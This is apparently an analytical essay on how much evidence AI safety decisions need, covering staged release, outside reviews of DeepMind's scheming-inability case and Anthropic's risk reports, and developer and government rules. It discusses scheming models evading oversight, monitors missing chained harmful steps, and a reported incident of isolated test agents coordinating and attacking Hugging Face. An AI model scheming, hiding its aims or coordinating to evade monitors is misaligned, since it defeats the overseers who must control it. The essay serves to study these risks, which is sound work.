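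A rule for stopping can greatly reduce the harm the experiment does. Suppose a new type of car is ten times as deadly as human drivers. Over 275 million miles it would cause about 30 deaths. If the regulator halted it at the first death, it would drive only about nine million miles on average. But the same rule would eventually halt a car exactly as safe as human drivers, after about 92 million miles on average. The first death should therefore lead to an investigation, and the earlier it happens, the more worried the investigators should be. Bishop and colleagues think it is reasonable to lose all confidence in a car that should have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres but has one in its first 100,000.

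Koopman and Wagner want thorough validation and engineering before the first deployment, then feedback from use and a company culture that takes it seriously. They would not rely on a stopping rule alone. That seems right to me, because a developer that skips the work before deployment is using the public to find faults it could have found itself.

### Disasters without warning and releases nobody can reverse

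Operating experience is weakest as evidence about rare catastrophes. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one each year has a 99% chance of running for ten years without one, so a decade without a catastrophe barely distinguishes it from a system that could never cause one.

Near misses can help in judging safety when milder incidents would precede a disaster. For example, one car might enter an empty construction zone before another hits a worker in one. But Zhao and colleagues caution that developers can't base safety claims on the trend in how often human drivers take over from the software. Harms that build up gradually, like those Li and colleagues describe, may leave no incident to record.

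Defenders of staged release can answer that the first stage doesn't have to meet the standard for the last. The earlier agent is worth +10 if safe and −200 if dangerous, so a developer should release it to everyone at once only if the chance of danger is below 4.8%. Suppose the developer first releases it to 1% of users, where the gains and losses are 1% as large. This trial exposes a dangerous agent 80% of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe one 5% of the time. The developer withdraws the agent after an alarm and otherwise releases it to everyone else.

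If the agent is safe, the plan is worth 0.1 + 0.95 × 9.9 = 9.5 on average. If it is dangerous, the plan costs 2 + 0.2 × 198 = 41.6. The trial is therefore worth starting if the chance of danger is below

9.5 / (9.5 + 41.6) = 18.6%.

The developer can accept almost four times as much doubt at the start without changing the standard for full release, because an agent with an 18.6% chance of being dangerous before the trial has only a 4.6% chance after getting through it.

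Much of this advantage disappears if the trial often fails to expose dangerous agents. This could happen if the fault appears only in rare situations, or if the agent behaves well until it has more power. If the trial exposed only 30% of dangerous agents, the developer could start only if the chance of danger was below 6.3%. The trial's small scale also gives no protection if a single failure could do the full damage, as it might with an agent that helped someone make a biological weapon.

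The developer must also be able to stop. California could take Waymo's cars off the freeways while the company kept testing with trained specialists, as EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can likewise limit access or restore an earlier version, although it can't undo harm already done. But if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers from training that are needed to run the model, people can copy them and remove the safeguards. The developer can't recall those copies, so the 4.8% limit applies from the first day.

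A developer could run the model on its own servers for a year before publishing the weights. This would provide evidence about ordinary use under the developer's safeguards and monitoring, but little about what people could do with a copy they had retrained to ignore those safeguards. To learn that before release, the developer would have to retrain copies itself and test them.

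## What outside reviewers found in AI safety cases

Developers usually write their own safety cases, so the people weighing the evidence work for the company that wants to deploy the system. Since 2025, outsiders have examined several of these arguments to check whether their conclusions were justified. One team spent three months reviewing a Google DeepMind safety case, and METR has reviewed a series of Anthropic's risk reports.

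### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Showing that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no such aims would have been very hard, so they argued that the model could not cause severe harm inside the company even if it had them.

In the first branch of the argument, Phuong and colleagues claimed that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it. They reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, and that AI would face similar oversight.

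The second branch covers what Gemini 2.5 Pro can do. The researchers gave it five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded from its poor results that it lacked at least one of the two abilities. If a model needs both abilities to cause severe harm, lacking either one prevents it from doing so.

Our confidence that a model can't cause severe harm depends heavily on whether that harm requires both stealth and situational awareness or just one of them. Suppose the tests justify 90% confidence that the model lacks stealth and 90% confidence that it lacks situational awareness, and that the two doubts are independent. If severe harm requires both abilities, we can be 99% confident that the model can't cause it. If either ability is enough, the same test results justify only 81% confidence.

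### How six outsiders reviewed it

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six reviewed that safety case. Each member spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield and Rushby developed for building and challenging safety arguments. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents.

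Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, to avoid being swayed by the others. They then drew up a model of the deployed system and worked out how it might cause harm. Two of them each checked the logic of one branch, then criticised each other's work. Throughout, the team tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

The reviewers listed 20 defeaters. DeepMind's researchers had already raised ten of them, including the possibility that an AI would act too fast for its human overseers. But the researchers didn't estimate the risk these doubts left or explain why it was acceptable, so the case is incomplete under Assurance 2.0.

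Two reviewers tried to weigh the test results by estimating how much likelier each result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They valued the exercise for making them look at the evidence from different angles, but found that its outputs "were not directly useful" because the probabilities were highly subjective and the tests overlapped. More precise calculation also could not settle the main disagreements, which were about whether the tests measured the right thing. This admission is significant because Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this way of weighing evidence.

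It is also hard to tell how much the rest of the method contributed, because the reviewers noticed many of the problems they eventually identified on their first reading, before any structured analysis. They had, however, studied Assurance 2.0 the week before. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety work noticed more. A developer in a hurry might therefore learn a good deal from having a few experienced people read the case separately and compare notes.

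### Severe harm without stealth

The reviewers looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm without exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, somebody had privileged access to important systems, nobody had to hide anything, and the ordinary checks failed.

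CrowdStrike is the stronger of the two examples. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. Knight Capital's loss is too small to meet that definition, but CrowdStrike's is large enough, and one counterexample refutes the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm.

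The reviewers also mention a third case, in which an employee deceived his employer on purpose, as a scheming model would. A junior trader at the French bank Société Générale hid unauthorised bets behind fictitious trades, and the bank lost €4.9 billion when it closed the bets in 2008. This case is a better answer to a defender of DeepMind's argument, who could reply that the first two were accidents and show that a bad change can get through, but not that a saboteur could count on it.

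The doubtful premise in DeepMind's safety case for Gemini was about people and companies, so more tests of the model could not have exposed the weakness. DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" in its diagram to support the premise, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI with human employees.

### Which system, and for how long?

The reviewers counted the eleven tests of situational awareness as about three distinct tests, because nine of them checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task. They thought only two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful support. They concluded that the results were moderate evidence that the model lacked the abilities these tests measured, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment.

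A deployed model has tools, memory, permissions and people around it. The reviewers divided such a system into eleven components and, by their account, DeepMind had tested only one, the language model itself. The other components can make up for what the model lacks. For example, an employee might give the model a password it could never have found, or a series of steps that each look harmless might together cause harm without any monitor flagging it.

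The reviewers also warned that copies of a model might coordinate through shared resources, and that somebody might give a test environment too much outside access. Three months later, OpenAI's supposedly isolated test agents communicated through a shared service and attacked Hugging Face. This happened at a different company, but it suggests that working out how a system could do harm is worth the time.

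It was unclear whether DeepMind's verdict on "internal deployment" covered use only within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Gmail. It was also unclear whether anyone had relied on the safety case when deciding to deploy the model. The reviewers acknowledge that they held a research paper to the standard of a deployment decision, which DeepMind might fairly object to, and add that the gaps they found are typical of the field. But DeepMind had cited the safety case in the model's public documentation, so readers could easily have taken it for more than a research exercise.

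DeepMind expected its safety case to hold for immediate successors within four months, but did not tie this period to anything measurable. The reviewers pointed out that situational awareness and planning make a model more useful, so DeepMind would be working to add the abilities whose absence made the model safe. They wanted the case to state what model behaviour would show that the case no longer held.

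### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

METR had much better access. For its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, which argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with that assessment.

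METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR a draft of its internal review, answered more than two dozen questions, and let METR read five passages removed from the public version. METR found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but thought more analysis would help in places.

In a third review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not the evidence for it. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model did so well on most of the relevant tests that the tests could no longer rule much out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who were asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

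According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest answer available in a survey of sixteen employees was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would therefore have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was 0.1%. Surveying a thousand employees with the same options would not have fixed this. METR treated the small sample as a minor problem and the choice of answers as a significant one.

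Anthropic contacted the five employees who initially gave higher answers to clarify what they had meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, although it had only summaries of the conversations. But if some employees had misread the question and answered too high, and others too low, rechecking just the high answers could only make the model look less capable. The survey's wording may have had a similar effect, since it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

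METR rated the reasoning behind each of Anthropic's main claims separately from the claim itself.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating of the reasoning | Does METR agree with the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
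| It would still be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

METR was uncertain about the second claim partly because AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. For example, AI might run and analyse all the experiments while people still choose the overall direction.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence beyond Anthropic's and would probably have disagreed without it. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model doing so in any dangerous field. Much of this additional evidence appeared only after the model's release, so although the verdict was probably right, the people who reached it did not yet have the evidence that now best supports it.

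METR asked Anthropic to survey more people, word the questions more neutrally, report how long each respondent had used the model, and let respondents give any percentage or at least choose "below 1%". It also suggested tracking how fast algorithms become more efficient and how much the company spends on AI research. Those figures might give earlier warning than a survey about whether the model can already replace a researcher.

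Anthropic could have vetoed publication of this review, which limits how independent it was. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything, and a veto would have been hard to hide because METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way. METR wants to end general vetoes in future reviews. Some reports get no outside review. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested one for the company's August 2026 report but had not.

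### What would change the decision-maker's mind?

A thorough review is of little use if the decision-maker doesn't understand the safety case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worry that time pressure and AI-written documents will lead to polished safety cases that nobody really understands. They propose that decision-makers show their understanding by passing tests. In one test, an expert plants errors in an analysis of the system for the decision-maker to find. In another, the decision-maker states what evidence would reverse their recommendation, in either direction. To pass, they must give conditions that are concrete, measurable and relevant to an important claim.

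A developer who deploys an AI agent after three passed tests could say that two failures in a row would stop the deployment, but one would not. Someone who says that any failure would stop it, or that nothing would, has not understood the decision.

Stating in advance what would change the verdict also makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result later. But a decision-maker can name a condition that will never occur or that nobody is checking for, so the statement is most useful if testers then look for the evidence it describes.

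The proposal came from an exercise about a fictional robotics company that wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The participants first tried to reuse DeepMind's safety case. That case relied on Google's oversight of its own employees and systems, which a customer wouldn't have. The company also wanted to avoid losses above $10 million, while the earlier reviewers had counted $1 billion as severe. The participants couldn't justify deployment, so they considered instead whether the company should keep investing in safety controls, and wrote the tests for that decision.

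Nobody has taken the tests yet, so we don't know whether they can distinguish people who understand a case from people who have memorised it. But writing them led one participant to admit not knowing where the case's safety target of 1 in 10,000 came from, even though the decision depended on it.

### Evidence from release day or from a whole life

Some safety engineers think AI developers have misunderstood what a safety case is. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, say developers typically present a system as safe because they could find nothing wrong with it at release. In aviation, by contrast, an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument. A safety case should cover the system from the start of development until it goes out of service.

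For an AI model, the record might start with what the developer removed from the training data, then cover training, testing, and anything that went wrong in use. Feakins and colleagues sketch such an argument about deception and dangerous weapons. Their sketch is only an illustration based on published research, so it doesn't show that any developer could supply the evidence.

A record of careful decisions is worth less in AI than in engineering, because AI developers can't predict what training will produce as well as engineers can predict how strong an engine part will be. But the record still affects what test results mean. Kutasov and colleagues found that a low rate of misbehaviour is much weaker evidence if the developer trained the model on scenarios like those in the test. The DeepMind reviewers similarly argued that tests of a model can't justify a high-stakes deployment without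 evidence about how the company updates and oversees it.

Bowen and colleagues read the British Ministry of Defence's 1997 standards as requiring evaluators only to "confirm a single compelling safety case", after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues call this reading questionable because the ministry has extensive guidance on managing systems throughout their lives, and safety engineers keep evaluating military systems until they go out of service.

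The ministry's 2023 standard supports them, since it requires contractors to review the safety argument when they change the system. But safety engineers have long complained about cases that are filed away and not used, so Bowen and colleagues may have accurately described bad practice. Completing a safety case is not a reason to stop testing. If another test could reveal a defeater, it may be worth running however compelling the case is.

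### Does writing a safety case discourage people from looking for danger?

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, argues that trying to show that a model is safe makes people less likely to look for evidence that it isn't. He expects developers to write bad safety cases, and doubts that pointing this out will make anyone take strong action. He would rather developers publish risk reports, which collect the evidence about current and near-future dangers whether or not it is reassuring. A risk report could include a safety case and criticism of it, and Greenblatt thinks developers should admit when they can no longer make a convincing safety case.

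DeepMind's researchers raised half of the 20 defeaters themselves, so writing a safety case did not stop them from seeing problems, though it may have made them too ready to leave those problems unresolved. Anthropic wrote a risk report instead, yet it asked leading questions in its survey and rechecked only the alarming answers. Two documents are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that changing the type of document won't remove the bias. The company still benefits from a reassuring answer, and a reviewer who tries to prove the system unsafe offsets that incentive more directly.

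### Claims too vague to check

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks much of this discussion is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She writes that companies and independent researchers need to produce far more concrete evidence, and publish as much of it as they can, before outsiders can audit much.

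Cotra expects three benefits from more openness. Companies could copy each other's safety methods and find out whether they work, which is difficult now because competitors have trouble sharing details privately. Scientists outside the companies, who gain less from rapid progress, could help set standards. And everyone could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. She admits that full openness isn't possible. For example, METR published its methods for the Hugging Face investigation, but not its prompts or code.

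The DeepMind review partly supports Cotra, because the reviewers had to define severe harm themselves before they could assess a claim about it. But they found the flaw in the central premise without access to the model, because DeepMind had published its argument step by step. Outsiders can therefore learn from an imprecise claim, including where it is imprecise. METR's third review supports Cotra more strongly, since evidence from outside Anthropic's report settled the question.

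METR has also begun producing evidence of the kind she wants. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, instead of reviewing what each company had written.

### What a review that finds nothing is worth

A single good counterexample can show that a safety verdict could be overturned without showing that the system is dangerous. The outside reviewers of Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed only that DeepMind had not shown that the model couldn't cause severe harm, not that it would.

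As with a clean test result, the value of a review that finds nothing depends on how often the reviewers would have found a serious flaw if there were one. Suppose 30% of safety cases have a serious flaw, and reviewers find it 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean review, the chance of a serious flaw falls from 30% to 15%. A second clean review would lower it to 6% if the new reviewers' mistakes were independent of the first team's. If the new reviewers had the same training and documents and missed the same things, the chance would stay at 15%.

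A rejection is weak evidence of a serious flaw if the reviewers reject nearly everything. If they rejected 95% of flawed cases and 90% of sound ones, a rejection would raise the chance of a serious flaw from 30% to only 31%. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case describe the gaps they found as typical of the field, so most current AI safety cases might fail a similar review. If so, a rejection by itself would tell us little about how Gemini compares with other models. The reviewers' specific findings are still useful because anyone can check them, for example by examining whether the CrowdStrike outage contradicts DeepMind's premise.

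Readers can check a review that found no serious flaws only if the reviewers publish what they looked for and what they were allowed to see. Nobody has measured how often AI safety reviewers miss serious flaws. A developer could measure this by planting a few errors in a safety case, as the August 2026 proposal suggests doing for decision-makers, and counting how many the reviewers find.

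## What developers and governments require

An outside reviewer who finds a flaw in a safety case usually has no power to stop the deployment. The outcome depends on the rules the developer has adopted and the laws it has to obey. As of December 2026, the main binding rules for the most capable AI models are the EU's AI Act and state laws such as California's SB 53. The developers' own safety frameworks are voluntary, as is an accord between AI companies and the White House. The strictest American measures are still proposals.

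### When a developer can't rule out danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any earlier Claude model, although it had not concluded that the model was dangerous enough to need them. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), since October 2024 the company had required "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds". A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, such as being able to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Anthropic had ruled this out for its earlier models but could not for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards.

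Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 describes a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with a Claude model as well. The first group scored 25% on average and people using Opus 4 scored 63%, each with a margin of 13 points, so the true improvement could have been modest or very large. Under Anthropic's own rule, that doubt was enough to require stronger safeguards than usual. If the rule had required proof of danger, Anthropic could have released the model with its usual safeguards.

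Developers can afford such a rule because safeguards give them a third option between deploying a system as it is and holding it back. Take the AI agent with a 10% chance of being dangerous, which is worth +10 if it is safe and −200 if it is dangerous. Suppose safeguards lower the gain to 8, because they sometimes block harmless requests, and the loss to 20. Deploying with safeguards then has an expected value of

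0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 20 = 5.2,

compared with −11 without them and 0 for holding back. Safeguards are the best choice whenever the chance of danger is between 1.1% and 28.6%, so even a rough estimate may be enough to decide.

Safeguards also make testing less valuable. The first test of this agent is worth 4.55 when the developer can only deploy or hold back, but 1.24 when the developer can also add safeguards, because a mistake then does less damage. If the agent passes two tests, its chance of being dangerous falls to 0.49%, and the developer would do better to remove the safeguards.

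In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a model that could use a web browser and other tools, as highly capable in biology, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In 2026, OpenAI could not rule out its highest level of cyber risk for GPT-6 Astra.

The rule works only if the safeguards suit the threat, and a developer that writes its own policy can redefine the threat. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its stronger security had to withstand. It explained that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting around the model's safeguards, which was more likely to happen through clever prompts than theft. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders would find it more convincing if Anthropic had made the change well before it needed to meet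 the standard.

Tests also rule out less as models improve, as Anthropic found when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 for automated research. A developer that strictly followed the rule would then have to apply the next level of safeguards to every new model, even if nobody yet knew how to build those safeguards.

### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since July, separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

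Under the recommendations, a developer "should make a strong argument" at each threshold that catastrophe is unlikely. For models with wide access to sensitive systems, for example, the argument has to show that they won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. But Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations unilaterally. It reasons that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the latest models.

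Anthropic mostly promises to explain its decisions. It will publish a risk report every three to six months that describes the evidence, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a senior official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Weighing risks against benefits resembles a value-of-information standard, but it doesn't require anyone to estimate the value of another test.

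The policy also does not define "strong". In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claims that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It offers four supporting claims. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" given experience with earlier models, and also given the alignment assessment of the current ones. It considers it "somewhat unlikely" given experiments with deliberately bad training, and also given how it trained these models.

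Each of these claims is weaker than the conclusion, so the argument depends on whether they support one another, which they could if they failed for different reasons. But if models had learned to recognise tests, both the assessment and the good record of earlier models could mislead Anthropic in the same way.

### Two verdicts on biology

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of two biological thresholds, which concerns weapons that already exist. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one, which concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

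A model crosses the higher threshold if it can stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. That means a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programmes could use the model to design and deploy such a weapon without recruiting one of them. This is hard to test directly because the testers would need rare expertise and could not safely carry out the whole project.

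Caution also takes more work at the higher threshold. Anthropic already had the safeguards for the lower one, so treating Opus 5.5 as dangerous required little new work. At the higher threshold, it recommends that developers secure their systems against well-resourced attackers, which would take far more effort. Anthropic's own plan is less demanding. It would apply safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of request, and advise policymakers on how to detect the most worrying threats.

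In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. That doubt applies more to the next model than to Mythos 5.2. If ability in biology jumped as suddenly as hacking ability did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, even a correct verdict on one model would give little warning of the jump in the next. Defenders of the tests could answer that Anthropic will test the next model too, but this helps only if the testing is finished before anyone can use the model to do harm.

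### A threshold Anthropic expects to cross

Anthropic has tried to get earlier warning of AI that speeds up its own development. One way to cross its threshold for such AI is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the previous rate, with automated research as a plausible main cause. If progress had been equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power each year, doubling the rate would make it an 81-fold increase, because two years of progress would fit into one.

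The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company told investors it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, reports that this model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the company was telling investors about a trend that includes future models, not about Mythos 5.2 alone.

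Acting on a forecast makes sense when proof may come too late to be useful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how long proof can take. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but in November it thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors speed up. Readers would have benefited from seeing that evidence, since much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR could still disclose that the redactions existed and which of its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence.

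Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report both covers a model that has crossed this threshold and leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. A forecast about future models doesn't clearly meet the first condition. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review anyway.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the problem of competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with "High" capability. For "Critical" capability, it requires safeguards during development as well. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide. A critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework's sections on safeguards mostly fail to specify a level of assurance,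 so it "isn't much of a commitment". Without that level, readers can't tell whether a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 attempts is good enough.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes a procedure for deciding whether to accept a risk. The new framework connects the company's practices to SB 53 and the EU's rules, but OpenAI still describes the older framework as the foundation.

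Google DeepMind relies more openly on safety cases. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, early-warning tests alert staff when a model may be approaching a critical capability level. If a model reaches that level, DeepMind must show how it has reduced the risk to a manageable level before an external launch. Its managers decide whether the argument is good enough.

OpenAI's standard can also fall when a competitor releases a risky model. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic's policy allows the company to make a related argument, based on how much its models add to the danger from other companies' models. If that argument plays a major part in a decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

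This has some logic, because if criminals can already use a rival's model, holding back a similar one prevents less harm, so the loss *L* from deploying an unsafe system is smaller. But every company can make the same argument by pointing to another. A second dangerous model also gives attackers another set of safeguards to try, and a rival's decision to deploy is no evidence that either model is safe. Anthropic at least promises to admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms.

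Anthropic has also made some promises that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a model that can automate AI research, it will require a strong argument that the risk is contained, and delay if necessary. If every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their precautions, but it promises much less if some rivals are careless.

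### What Europe and California require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A developer can show that it complies by following the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them.

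The Code combines a best-available standard with a threshold standard. Developers must use "state of the art" methods for tasks such as testing models. They must also define in advance how much risk they will accept, using measurable levels, at least one of which the model has not reached. They must leave a safety margin for uncertainty and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

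Requiring both is better than requiring either alone, because a developer can't excuse a dangerous model by saying that better tests don't exist, or excuse a weak test by saying that the model passed. But the developer still chooses what counts as acceptable, and a lenient standard makes the rest of the procedure much less useful, though the Commission's AI Office can challenge it.

The Code also requires developers to update their report on a model when they have reason to think its justification no longer holds. For their most capable models on the market, they must generally do so at least every six months.

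California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new or substantially modified model. They must also report serious safety incidents and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law sets no maximum level of risk and gives officials no power to block a release, so a developer could comply and still deploy a model on weak evidence.

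Legislators chose this approach partly because they lacked the evidence to write stricter rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that acting too early might fix poor rules in place, while waiting might leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. Its "trust but verify" approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

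Britain has no comparable law for these models. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade addressed safety evidence before release. Such committees can recommend a law but not impose one.

### What Washington does and what it might do

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A developer who doesn't know the criteria can't work out which further test might change the verdict. The public can't tell whether officials held a model back because of strong evidence of danger, weak evidence of safety or something else.

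The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would in effect turn this practice into a licensing system, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would verify its safety. A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, also relies on independent verifiers and would let the government block dangerous models, but contains no binding federal safety standards.

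The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards. Regulators could limit how quickly capabilities grow, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin, much longer than the time between the releases of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

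Testing before internal use would address Marius Hobbhahn's worry that a misaligned model could do harm before anyone decides whether to release it. It would also require regulators to judge a model before it has any record of use. Liability applies later and makes developers bear more of the cost if a doubtful verdict turns out to be wrong.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six AI companies agreed, under an accord with the White House, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The government's minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The auditor requirement specifies who examines the evidence but not how good it has to be. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers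 can't change companies' behaviour on their own. She wants measurement standards and a duty to fix the faults that testers find.

### A waiting period instead of a standard

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. According to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and keep developers' existing liability for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but thinks even the best company's precautions are "woefully inadequate".

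The speed limit proposed by Anthropic CEO Amodei is a waiting period during which a developer could not use its newest model to help build the next one. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic will begin with 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). He says the company may lengthen the period later.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares frontier AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop instead of slowing down slightly. If self-improving AI needed six more generations to reach a critical level, a 14-day wait for each generation would add only 84 days in total.

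A waiting period also differs from a standard of evidence because it ends on a fixed date, whatever anyone has learned. It gives testers time to find a problem, which is useful if they are close to finishing and have the staff. But a developer could run no tests during the 14 days and still meet the requirement.

Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security, and it decides for itself what counts as satisfactory. During the delay, it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

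### The rules compared

The table gives each rule's default when the evidence is inconclusive. The bills could change before Congress votes on them.

| Rule | Status | Standard of evidence | Who has to make the case | Default under doubt | Duty to retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
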